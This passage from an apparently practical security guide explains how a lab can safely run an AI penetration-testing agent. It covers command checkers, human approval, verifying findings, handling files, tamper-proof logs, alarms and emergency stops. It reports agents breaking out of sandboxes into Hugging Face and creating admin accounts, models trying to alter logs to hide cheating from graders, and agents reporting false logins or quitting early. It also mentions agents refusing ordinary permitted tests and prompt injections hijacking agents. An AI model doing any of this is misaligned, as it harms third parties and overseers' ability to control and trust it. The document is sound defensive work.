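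None of these tests involved penetration testing, where the checker's job is harder. For example, its standard rules block an agent from searching for usable credentials, which is ordinary work in the shop engagement. The lab would have to rewrite the rules and test them again. A good method, from *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), is to present the same operation under four different authorisations. For the shop, the lab could submit the request for five records with approval, without approval, after 17:00 and for a system outside the scope. If the checker gives the same answer each time, it is reacting only to the wording.

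A model checker adds modest overhead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* mentions a small effect on speed and on the amount of text processed, and still recommends an isolated environment. Fixed rules add almost no overhead, but somebody has to write and update them.

How much a model checker helps also depends on how well the agent resists prompt injection on its own. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, OpenAI's checker cut the success rate of prompt injections against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. Against the newest Claude models, injections succeeded in 0.09% of attempts without a checker and in none with Anthropic's checker.

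Brauchler calls such safeguards statistical and expects attackers to get past every one eventually. The lab can still use a model checker if it can refuse a request or hold it for Lindqvist but can never permit something the fixed rules forbid. Its false alarms then delay work, and its misses leave the lab no worse off than it would be without the checker. Claude Code also hands over to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A similar limit would have alerted somebody to the agent that tried the delete function seven times.

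### What goes to a person, and what the person sees

For the shop, the lab could sort actions as follows:

| Automatic | Needs Lindqvist's approval | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Port scans of the permitted addresses | Exploiting a weakness, 9:00 to 17:00 | Changing or deleting the shop's existing data |
| Reading public pages | Reading up to five customer records | Overloading a service |
| Up to three default passwords per account | Logging in with a password found on a server | Contacting any system out of scope |
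| Marked reviews from a test customer | Any request the model checker has held | Editing the scope file or the logs |

The orchestrator checks the forbidden column first, and no approval can override it. NVIDIA recommends the same order but would have a person decide on unlisted actions case by case. Under the shop's scope file, the orchestrator refuses them, because Lindqvist needs Haddad's consent to extend the scope and shouldn't be able to do so with one hurried click.

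When the agent's request for five records reaches her, the screen could show this, where db-check stands for the lab's own tool:

```yaml
command: db-check --host shop.example.com --page /search --table customers --rows 5
address: 203.0.113.20
rule: reading_customer_data, approval required, max_records 5
records_read_so_far: 0
effect: the lab will see personal data of 5 real customers
can_be_undone: no
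earlier_steps: request 208 found the weakness, request 211 counted the records
approval: for one use, until 14:20
```

The orchestrator fills in every line from its own records and from text that the lab wrote for each tool. It leaves out the model's summary, which could be wrong or shaped by an attacker. Brauchler gives the example of an assistant that asks its user to approve a friend request when approving it would actually transfer money. Anthropic found that its checker performed worse when it also saw the agent's messages and tool results, and people may well be influenced in the same way.

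Hossain and colleagues measured how much the display matters. They had 80 volunteers judge 960 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the volunteers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The user's original limits and a log of all earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% |
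| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of rearranging that information is uncertain, since the adjusted estimate ranges from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best display, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Lindqvist's approval should cover only the action she saw. When she approves, the orchestrator computes a fingerprint of the command, the address and any file the command uses. It computes the fingerprint again just before sending the command, and if anything has changed, the approval no longer counts. If the command runs a script, the screen has to show the script, and the orchestrator sends the worker its own approved copy. Otherwise, a program on the worker could replace the file while Lindqvist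 was reading it.

### How often people approve

People approve nearly everything coding agents request. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of requests, and later put the figure at 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the model checker blocked 89% of them. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is habituation, the tendency to pay less attention to something that keeps recurring. Testers refused six of the 116 commands that the checker let through, so the two together would have caught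 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the checker, and the testers had nothing of their own at stake. Lindqvist knows her client and answers for the result, so she will probably do better than they did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, including the shop's databases. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did far better than the testers, but their only task was reviewing requests, half of which were unsafe. Lindqvist will see few unsafe requests among many safe ones, and attention fades under those conditions.

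Some people respond to frequent approval requests by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 incident reports and found that failures in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the approval request didn't show what the action would do.

People tend to put off permission decisions even when they can make them in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a software background who supervised a simulated assistant. One group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Later, 148 actions that went beyond the task got through, 133 of them because a participant approved them when asked. The share of overreach this group blocked was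 20.1 percentage points lower than for people who decided on each action individually.

The shop's lab can avoid that outcome by using "approval required" only where the decision depends on something nobody can know before the test. Everything else should be automatic or forbidden. Isolation also helps, because harmless work inside the worker needs no approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatically approving sandboxed commands cut Claude Code's approval requests by 84%.

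The lab can also copy Anthropic's experiment to test whether its reviewers are paying attention. The orchestrator would occasionally show Lindqvist a request that she should refuse, and would not carry it out even if she approved it. If she did approve it, a colleague should take over reviewing requests for a while.

### Approving once for many uses

Many products have a button that approves an action and all future repeats of it. NVIDIA says that "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control" for actions that would break the isolation.

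The objection makes sense because both the request and the circumstances can change after the first use. Suppose Lindqvist approves the database tool at 14:06 to read five customer records, and her approval covers any use of the tool for the rest of the day. At 16:00 a planted review hijacks the agent, which then uses the tool to read a table of staff passwords. Lindqvist would have refused this request, but she never sees it.

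Standing approvals also tend to be far too broad. Anthropic found that about half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking for approval. Many of these rules covered every command that starts with "python", which is nearly the same as allowing everything. The model Anthropic uses to check commands therefore ignores such broad rules.

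However, approving every instance means more requests, which leads to more habituation, and NVIDIA also warns about that. Approving a list of exact actions together is a good compromise. If the agent wants to check 12 pages of the shop for the same weakness, the orchestrator can show Lindqvist all 12 commands at once. Her approval lets each command run once, and checking a thirteenth page needs a new approval. People may also read such a list more critically than a single command. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see and only 3% of individual requests, though many of the plan rejections may have nothing to do with safety.

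## Checking findings, code and files before they are used

Command checks and approval gates limit what the agent does to the shop. The agent also returns material to the lab, including a list of vulnerabilities, scripts that demonstrate them, scan results and a draft report. Lindqvist will act on this material, and Haddad's developers may spend days fixing whatever the report lists.

### A successful login that never happened

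An agent testing a university's network wrongly reported that it had logged in to a server with a default password. Its evidence was the reply "200 OK", the standard code for a successful web request. The server had rejected the password and sent the agent back to the login page, and the code meant only that this page had loaded. Anyone using a browser would have seen the login form again.

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, describe this case. They had ten professionals and several agents test the same live network of about 8,000 machines. The professionals had up to ten hours of active work, and the researchers counted only the first ten hours of the longer agent runs. Two of the entries below are versions of ARTEMIS, the researchers' own system, in which one model directs a changing group of others.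 The counts of valid findings follow from the percentages in the paper:

| Who tested | Findings submitted | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals together | 71 | 69 (97%) |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 9 (82%) |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 (55%) |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 (57%) |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 (57%) |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 (80%) |

The professionals submitted 2 false findings and the agents submitted 14, although the agents submitted far fewer findings overall. Three other systems found nothing, two because they refused the task and one because it stalled early. The better version of ARTEMIS still came second among all participants, on a score that rewarded severe and technically difficult findings, so an agent can be good at testing even when its reports are unreliable.

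ARTEMIS already had a module that checked whether each finding was relevant and reproducible. The false findings in the table passed that check, which is a good reason for the lab to run its own check outside the agent.

The study is small, its models date from 2025, and the university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes of this kind, but the underlying difficulty remains. *ATOBench* (2026) points out that the same agent chooses what to try and decides what the replies prove, and that the target may be sending false replies. A model can describe a misread reply as confidently as a real break-in, so Lindqvist can't judge whether a finding is real by how well it is written.

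### From a report to a test

On Thursday the agent submits finding 17, "Critical: broken access control exposes the complete customer database". Lindqvist first restates it as a claim that can turn out to be false:

```yaml
finding: 17
claim: customer-a can read an order that belongs to customer-b
steps:
  - log in as customer-a
  - request the order page with customer-b's order number
true_if: the page contains the random text in customer-b's delivery note
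control: the same steps with an order number that does not exist
```

The claim about the "complete customer database" is gone because the agent never tested it. Some reports have nothing left at this stage, such as one based only on an old version number.

The lab then repeats the steps without a model, on a new worker that has none of the agent's files. A short program written by the lab sends the listed requests through the egress proxy and the credential broker. Running the agent's own script would be weaker evidence, because it might depend on something left on the old worker or simply print "vulnerable" whatever the result. The scope file's approvals and limits still apply, so the test uses invented orders.

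The result should depend on a value the model had no access to. Once the agent's run is over, Haddad types 20 random characters into the delivery note of customer-b's order, so neither the agent's script nor its report can contain them. If the lab's program finds them on a page that the shop sent to customer-a, customer-a did read the order.

*Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) uses similar evidence for other weaknesses. An attack said to run code must trigger a function the researchers prepared, and one said to read forbidden files must print the contents of a planted file. For attacks that run system commands, the test deletes old traces before each attempt so that an earlier success can't count again. On the shop's server, Haddad could plant a file that the web server can read but never publishes. Random text also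 exposes most decoys, because a fake system can imitate a successful login but doesn't contain the text Haddad typed.

### The control case

A test that always passes is useless, so the lab also runs it where it should fail. For the false login at the university, the control would have been a second attempt with a deliberately wrong password. The server would again have replied "200 OK", and the claim would have collapsed within a minute. (In the shop engagement, such an attempt should count towards the three tries per account.)

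*From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) examined 30 cases in which a script tested for a known vulnerability, using a repaired version of the software as a control. The scripts reported "vulnerability triggered" in 17 cases. In 11 of those, the same signal appeared on the repaired version, so the flaw had not caused it. Some scripts simulated the vulnerability by crashing the program themselves. Others counted intended behaviour as a flaw.

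The scripts also missed 4 of the 10 genuine signals. In one case, an attack ran code on the target, but the script was waiting for a marker file that did not exist. The rates are rough because there were only 30 cases, and the true detection rate for genuine signals could be anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

The lab has no repaired copy of the live shop, so as a control it can use an order number that doesn't exist, as in finding 17, or fix the fault on its rehearsal copy and run the test there. The best control is to run the same test again after Haddad's developers have repaired the page, when it should fail.

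Automatic checks can be very accurate if their builders know what to look for. *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can be led to create vulnerabilities, rechecked 100 of its automatic "vulnerable" verdicts by hand, 20 from each of five kinds of weakness. All 100 were correct. For a random sample of that size, this would put the false-alarm rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. But the researchers had built the test systems themselves and knew that each flaw was exploitable. A lab testing an unfamiliar shop has to invent a new check for nearly every finding, and will get some of those checks wrong.

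A second model can help with these checks. In *AnyPoC* (2026), one model writes a demonstration of a suspected bug and another repeats it in a fresh environment, with instructions to trust its own run over the first model's evidence. This catches invented results, and the second model can also detect demonstrations that work only with settings nobody uses. Since the checker is also a model and reads what the first one wrote, the lab should let it reject or improve tests but leave the final verdict to an ordinary program and a person.

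### Judging severity

The replay of finding 17 succeeds and the control fails as it should. Lindqvist can't judge from the test how serious the flaw is, so she looks at the order numbers of the two test customers. If they are consecutive, anyone with an account could probably collect every order in the shop by counting upwards. If they are long and random, an attacker would first have to learn a number from somewhere else. The agent's rating of "critical" may be right in the first case but is too high in the second.

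She also has to check the area around a finding, because a valid but minor finding can distract from a more serious flaw nearby. In the study by Lin and colleagues, 80% of the professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a remote-control web page. ARTEMIS reached the same page, reported some weak settings and moved on. It found the serious flaw only when the researchers gave it strong hints. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers refused to load its page.

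### Forty candidates and one lost vulnerability

As a hypothetical example, suppose the agent has produced 40 candidate findings by Thursday evening, of which 10 are real. At 45 minutes each, Lindqvist would need 30 hours to check them all and would spend most of that time on false findings. She does not have 30 hours before the engagement ends.

The lab therefore runs its reproduction test first. The test passes 9 of the 10 real findings and 2 of the 30 false ones:

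| | Real | False | Total | Time by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 10 | 30 | 40 | 30 hours |
| Passed by the test | 9 | 2 | 11 | 8.25 hours |
| Rejected by the test | 1 | 28 | 29 | 21.75 hours, if she checked them |

The test saves Lindqvist 21.75 hours, or about 15 after subtracting ten minutes of preparation per candidate. But it also leaves one real vulnerability in a pile that nobody plans to read, and the shop will believe that the vulnerability doesn't exist.

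The trade-off would be much worse with a poor test. If it performed like the scripts in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, it would miss 4 of the 10 real findings and pass 16 or 17 false ones, leaving Lindqvist with about 17 hours of work.

Within one engagement, Lindqvist would do better to choose which rejects to check than to take the usual random sample. Checking 5 of the 29 at random takes 3.75 hours and gives her a 17% chance of including the lost finding. The test should report "confirmed", "not confirmed" or "could not run", because an expired login or a timeout doesn't show whether the claim is true. Suppose the test could not run for 6 of the 29 rejects. Checking those takes 4.5 hours, and a real finding is more likely to be among them than among the rejects whose tests ran properly and found nothing. She should then check the rejects that would do the most damage if they were real.

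Random samples of rejects become useful when the lab pools them across many engagements. If it checks 5 random rejects in each of ten similar engagements and finds 2 real vulnerabilities among the 50, it can estimate that about 4% of its rejects are real. With 29 rejects per engagement, that would be about 12 real vulnerabilities among the 290 rejects. The sample is too small for a precise figure, but it is enough to show that the test needs work. *MOSAIC-Bench*'s audit could not have found wrongly rejected cases, because its researchers sampled only the verdicts their check had accepted.

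The lab can also plant known weaknesses in the rehearsal copy and count how many the test confirms. Neither method finds a vulnerability that the agent never reported.

### Maintainers who receive such reports every day

Open-source maintainers have more experience with AI-written vulnerability reports than most security labs, and their experience has changed quickly. The best-documented case is curl, a data transfer program that comes with macOS and Windows. In 2025, fewer than one in twenty of the reports the project received described a real vulnerability, and many were fluent nonsense that took a long time to disprove. The project stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026.

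By April, its lead developer Daniel Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the nonsense reports had stopped. Almost every report now showed signs of AI use, and most were very good. The share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back at 15 to 16%, about the same as before AI tools became common. Ending the rewards may explain part of the change, since it removed the motive for sending in bad reports. But maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend in his informal poll, so the tools had probably improved as well.

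Better reports have not reduced the work, because they were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025 and only 16% described a vulnerability. Many of the others described ordinary bugs. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 12 June 2026 mentions an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits who spent a week on curl, presumably with OpenAI's models, and produced 22 issues. At that point the project was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability. A reproduction test would not necessarily have filtered out the ordinary bugs, because a bug can be reproducible and still be of no use to an attacker.

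The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July so that they could recover. Stenberg (2026) called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He later announced that the release planned for 14 October would fix 22 vulnerabilities, one rated high severity. The maintainers therefore could not ignore reports permanently.

A lab that forwards all 40 candidates to Haddad puts him in the same position as curl's maintainers, except that he has fewer people and is paying for the work.

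### One way out for files

A finding may come with a Python script, a screenshot and raw scan results, all created on a worker where an opponent's code may have been running. Isolating the worker does not protect other computers on which someone opens these files. Pasquini and colleagues warn that an opponent can hide malicious code in a file meant for the tester, who then runs it while inspecting the file on their own computer.

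All files therefore leave the worker through the single inspected channel, for which the agent fills in a form like this:

```yaml
send_file:
  path: /work/order-check.py
  kind: script | scan_result | screenshot | report_text
  finding: 17
```

The orchestrator copies the file, up to a size limit, into one fixed folder under a name it chooses, such as web-shop-0042.txt, and keeps the original name only as a note. It rejects links, because they could point to one of the orchestrator's own files. It does not unpack archives, because the files inside could be written under names it didn't choose, and a small archive can expand until it fills the disk. No program on the orchestrator runs or loads anything from this folder.

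Next, the lab's software checks that the content matches the declared kind. A screenshot must open as an image in a process with no other privileges. The lab then saves a new copy made only from the pixels, which drops anything else hidden in the file. Scripts and report text must be plain text. The orchestrator refuses documents that can contain small programs, such as office files, because they are not on the list of accepted kinds.

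A virus scanner is worth running, and a model can point out suspicious lines, but a clean result from either is not enough reason to open a file on a laptop. A model can miss hidden code, as happened with the bait that Pasquini and colleagues designed. Lindqvist therefore opens files on a disposable virtual machine that has no network connection, no saved logins and no folders shared with her computer. She copies any passage she needs for the client report as plain text, then deletes the machine.

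### Exploit code and suggested packages

Some weaknesses need a working demonstration, called a proof-of-concept exploit. Before the lab runs one against the live shop, Lindqvist reads it line by line and cuts it down to the steps that prove the claim. She removes any address other than the shop's, anything that writes or deletes, and any block of encoded text whose purpose she can't explain. If the script is too long to read, she has the agent write a shorter one and starts the review again.

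Haddad's developers will want to run the script themselves, on computers that hold the shop's source code and passwords. For a flaw like finding 17, the lab can describe the two requests in words instead of sending the script. If the developers need a script, the lab should send only the version that Lindqvist has reviewed and signed with her own key.

Scripts often depend on software packages written by other people, and a model may suggest a plausible-sounding package that does not exist. An attacker who notices that models keep inventing the same name can publish a malicious package under it. The model may also suggest a malicious package whose name is nearly the same as a popular one's. The worker is fairly safe because the lab's mirror contains only packages the lab has chosen. The danger is greater when Lindqvist installs the package on her own machine to get the script working, or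 when the client report recommends it as part of a repair and Haddad's developers install it on the shop's server.

Before anyone installs a suggested package, somebody at the lab should find the official site of the project it supposedly belongs to and confirm that the site names that exact package. They should check how long the package has existed and who publishes it, then record the exact version and the file's hash. If it first appeared only last week, they should have a very good explanation for that before installing it. Installing a package can run code, so the first installation should be on a disposable machine. The same checks apply to every package the report mentions, including those in its suggested fixes.

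### Text that other software reads

Scan results do harm most easily when a program processes them before a person sees them. Suppose an attacker puts web code in the title of one of the shop's pages. The scanner copies the title into its results, and the orchestrator shows them on the web page where Lindqvist follows the test. If that page inserts the title unchanged, her browser runs the attacker's code while she is logged in with permission to approve actions.

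The same text may later pass through other programs. A spreadsheet can treat a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula. A line break inside a page title can create what looks like a separate entry in a log. Control characters can make a terminal hide part of a line. If the draft report links to an image, the program that displays the report may fetch the image automatically, and the requested web address can carry confidential text to whoever runs the image's server.

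*Output Handling and Downstream Trust*, a catalogue of tests from the security company AppSec Labs, recommends following a model's output to every place it ends up, including tickets, notifications, logs and exported documents. It treats each place as a separate test, because a product may handle hostile text correctly in its chat window but not when exporting it. For the shop, these places might include the orchestrator's web page, the findings database, the report template and the spreadsheet Haddad asked for.

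Web pages, databases and spreadsheets each need text from the target converted differently so that it isn't treated as an instruction. The text should therefore be converted where it enters each program, because one general clean-up at the start isn't enough. The program that first reads the scanner's files should run without access to secrets, accept only the fields it knows and reject files that are too large or too deeply nested. The lab can run a harmless trial in a few minutes by giving a page on its rehearsal copy the title `<b>test</b>`, scanning it and checking every place where the title appears. If "test" appears in bold anywhere, the program displaying it is interpreting text from the target as code.

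### Who wrote and who checked each statement

The report Haddad receives will mix the agent's sentences, scanner results and Lindqvist's judgements, all in the same confident tone. He needs to know the source of each statement, and an investigator will too if one turns out to be wrong.

Asking authors to declare their use of AI is unreliable. Curl added a question about it to its reporting form, but according to LWN, a news site for open-source software, people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Those reporters had money to gain. Lab staff have less reason to hide their use of AI, but by the end of the week they may not remember which paragraphs it wrote.

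The orchestrator can keep the record automatically. It numbers each statement when the text first enters the draft and stores its origin. A separate verification field stays empty until a person fills it in and signs with their own key, which the agent can't use. If anyone changes the wording afterwards, the signature no longer matches and the orchestrator clears the field. This matters because a model asked to polish the style can easily change "one order" to "orders".

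For the shop, part of the record might look like this:

| Statement | Origin | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-a could read an order of customer-b | Agent | Lindqvist, by replay on a clean worker; control failed as expected |
| Other customers' orders are probably exposed too | Lindqvist | Inferred from consecutive order numbers; not tested on real customers |
| A configuration file contains a password for the payment account | Agent | Lindqvist read the file; nobody tried the password |
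| The order page should check who owns an order | Agent | Lindqvist agrees; the shop's developers have not reviewed it |
| The agent found no weakness in the product administration pages | Agent | Log shows 41 pages requested over three hours; no independent test |

Haddad doesn't need all of this in the main text. A line under each finding can state who drafted it, who confirmed it and how, with the full record in an appendix. Unverified statements can stay in the report if they are useful, but they have to be labelled as such.

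"No weakness found", the last row, is the hardest result to check because there is no effect to reproduce. An agent may report that it found nothing after hardly looking. On the university's network, Codex declared itself finished in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while the professionals kept submitting findings throughout their allotted time. For each such result, the report should therefore list the pages, accounts and methods the agent tried, taken from the orchestrator's log rather than the agent's own summary. If the log shows that the agent opened only three pages, Lindqvist can send it back or test the rest herself.

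## Logging the model's activity and stopping a run

An agent that broke into the payment provider on Wednesday can still hand in a tidy report about the shop on Friday. To find out what it did, the lab needs a record that neither the agent nor any program on the worker could have written or changed. No single component sees everything, so several of them have to contribute:

| What to record | Which component writes it | Why the lab needs it |
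|---|---|---|
| Every tool call, with the exact command sent to the worker | Orchestrator | The command may differ from the model's description of it |
| Every network connection, allowed or refused, with address, time and amount of data | Egress proxy and host firewall | A program on the worker can connect without any tool call |
| The account or token used for each request | Credential broker and login server | Two runs may open the same page under different accounts |
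| Every approval and refusal, with what the screen showed | Orchestrator | Lindqvist may later have to prove what she agreed to |
| Every change to the scope file, network rules, instructions or model version | The system that stores the settings | Version 4 of the scope may permit what version 3 forbade |

The components label their entries with the run's identifier and set their clocks from the same source, so an investigator can put the parts together. For the five customer records that the agent read on Wednesday, the result might be:

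```yaml
run: agent-7f3a91
tool_call: database_weakness, 5 records from customers
approval: ruth.lindqvist, one use, 14:06:12
command_sent: 14:06:15, fingerprint matches the approved command
account_used: none
connections: 203.0.113.20 port 443, 18 kilobytes received
scope_file: version 3
```

Eighteen kilobytes is a plausible size for five records. If the proxy had logged 40 megabytes, Lindqvist would know that something other than the approved command had run.

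Each component immediately sends its log entries to a separate server, which accepts new entries but doesn't let the sender edit or delete old ones. The worker has no route to this server. The lab must not store the server's administrator password with its other secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets in July 2026, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool.

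Every entry also contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so deleting an entry breaks the chain. If Lindqvist sends Haddad the latest fingerprint each evening, Haddad can use it to detect whether the lab later changes that day's entries. The orchestrator stops the run if the log server stops responding.

### What the model's own account is worth

The lab should also keep the agent's messages, its notes and any written reasoning the provider makes available. These records help explain an action, but they can't prove whether it happened.

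OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes models that tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from an automated grader. None of the attempts that OpenAI observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read. The models described these attempts openly in their reasoning, which helped investigators find them, but another model might not do so. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, and says the company measures it before deployment.

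The lab can therefore stop a run solely because the model's reasoning includes a statement such as "this server belongs to someone else, but I'll try the password". To close an investigation, it always needs evidence other than the model's statement that it stayed within scope.

### Six harmful runs among 141,006

Lindqvist can't read every log as it arrives, so software has to alert her when something looks wrong. That is difficult in a security lab because, as Irregular reports, existing monitoring tools also flag most of the legitimate attacks. The company considers manual review necessary but insufficient for this amount of data.

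Even a good alarm performs badly when harmful runs are rare. Irregular's rate was below 1 in 10,000, and Anthropic's first review found 6 among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. Suppose an alarm catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- True alerts: 0.90 × 6 = 5.4
- False alerts: 0.01 × 141,000 = 1,410

Only about 1 alert in 260 would be real. Checking them all at half an hour each would take about 700 hours, and the reviewer would probably stop expecting to find anything long before the end. The alarm would have to misfire on no more than about 1 in 26,000 harmless runs for half the alerts to be real.

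A second check on the flagged runs would leave about 14 false alerts and 5 true ones if it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes. But two language models that both mistake authorised attacks for crimes will tend to do so on the same runs, so the real improvement would be smaller.

The lab can do better with an alarm that requires no judgement, such as one triggered by any attempted connection to an address outside the scope file. The proxy only has to check the address against the list, whatever the traffic looks like. All six harmful runs reached systems outside the exercise, so this alarm would have caught them all, provided it covered all the traffic. It would probably have gone off in other runs too, whenever a model opened a harmless public page. Those alerts would still have been useful, because the environment was supposed to have no internet connection and the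 first alert would have exposed the fault.

The lab can remove the causes of these false alarms, such as a program on the worker that checks for updates. Few false alarms should remain after a day of rehearsal.

The alarm misses harm inside the scope, such as deleted orders. It also misses traffic that leaves through a permitted service or through the shop's own servers. The lab needs alarms on other facts for these cases:

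- The package mirror opens an outgoing connection.
- An administrator account appears that nobody at the lab created.
- Somebody presents a token after its run has ended.
- The shop's database returns more customer records than Lindqvist approved.

OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate program has a reason to touch. In a penetration test, a fake password on the shop's server would catch an agent that was doing its job, so the lab should plant decoys only on its own systems, for example in the mirror's settings.

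### Eight weeks of signals at OpenAI

An alarm is useful only if somebody acts on it and knows about the earlier ones. Before its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had several warnings that they were misusing its internal package service, but different people had seen them. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the service to exchange messages, and cases of disallowed internet access |
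| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports scanning inside the research network. Responders trace it to a cybersecurity evaluation and the message exchange. On-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone has gained administrator control of the service. They open a security incident, take the service offline, preserve its storage and revoke the agents' credentials |
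| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume on a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool reports unusual use of identities. OpenAI begins to stop the evaluation |
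| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

Willison notes that Hugging Face did not yet know which model was behind the attack when it published its disclosure on 16 July. The model's operator didn't know either.

The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message exchange or its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They treated the break-in as a fault in one service, repaired the weakness they knew about and restarted. If they had seen the May observation, they would have known that agents had already been reaching the internet without permission, and they might have kept the evaluations paused.

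In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), Jake Williams calls it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI did not add monitoring once it knew its agents were exploiting the service. OpenAI did remove a shared password in July and restrict the requests that agents could make, but Williams is right about the monitoring. These evaluations ran without the monitors that read a model's reasoning, which OpenAI already used elsewhere.

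OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company had improved them using lessons from that incident, so the result is weak evidence of how they would handle a different one.

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read the 956 secrets, took control of a machine underneath their sandbox and created a new administrator account. A lab that investigates before disconnecting the agent gives it that time. Jeff Brown of IANS points out that at Hugging Face the agents went from one compromised machine to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours, so a daily review of the logs could also have been too late.

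IANS advises organisations to define in advance when unexpected agent behaviour becomes an incident, and to compare activity across runs. The shop's scope file defines this in its list of stop conditions. To compare runs, the lab can keep one notebook of odd events, sorted by the system involved, and require whoever opens an incident to read the earlier entries for that system. The responders on 5 July would then have seen an entry from May that read "agents leave messages in the package service".

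### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's changes fall under isolation, monitoring and response. The company has doubled its network controls and now requires virtual machines for high-risk code. By November, it was training its most advanced models without live internet access and having teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to break out.

Monitoring had mainly covered the internal use of advanced models and their larger training runs. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the system that replaced it. Small classifiers examine the model's internal activity for every piece of text it generates and pass anything worrying to slower automated investigators. This is the two-stage check from the calculation above, with the advantage that the stages use different evidence and may therefore make different mistakes. By November,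 the new monitoring covered all internal deployments that use tools.

The new response rule is the easiest to copy. Responders have 30 minutes after receiving a severe alert to show that it is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This makes pausing the default, which it wasn't on 27 June, when the evaluation continued because nobody thought it had to stop. The rule works only if false alarms are rare, because with 1,410 of them the lab would hardly ever be running a test. OpenAI is also building tools to halt every run of a given kind at once, and to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers an alert.

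### Stopping the shop test

On Friday 8 January, three days before the engagement, the lab and Haddad rehearse an emergency on the copy of the shop, with a lab machine standing in for the payment provider. In the scenario, Haddad telephones at 15:20 to say the provider has reported a strange login from the shop's own server. The lab's alarms have not gone off because the worker has contacted only permitted addresses.

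Anyone at the lab may stop a run, and so may Haddad, without first proving that something is wrong. Lindqvist is in a meeting, so the colleague who answers the telephone presses the stop button. The steps are:

1. **Cut the network from outside.** The egress proxy refuses all traffic from the worker and closes the connections that are already open, since a firewall may let those continue after a rule changes. The office router blocks the same traffic independently. Nobody asks the agent to stop, because this step has to work even if the agent ignores the request.

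2. **Freeze the worker and related runs.** The orchestrator sends no more commands and starts no new runs. The host pauses the virtual machine without switching it off, because its memory may hold a program that was never saved to disk. The lab needs a current list of everything it is running. OpenAI reported all work with the models involved shut down by 23 July, then found another copy and shut it down on 29 July.

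3. **Revoke credentials.** The login server and the broker cancel every token and session from the run, and the lab replaces the key for the model provider's service. Staff also look for accounts that the lab never issued. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. If an intruder may have read a key that signs tokens, the lab has to replace that key, because its holder can simply make new tokens.

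4. **Preserve the evidence.** The lab copies the worker's memory and disk, the proxy's records and the agent's conversation, computes a fingerprint of each copy and investigates only the copies. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage, and this helped to connect the two investigations. Cleaning up first could have destroyed that link. Courts and authorities may also want the material. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena and other states had asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios.

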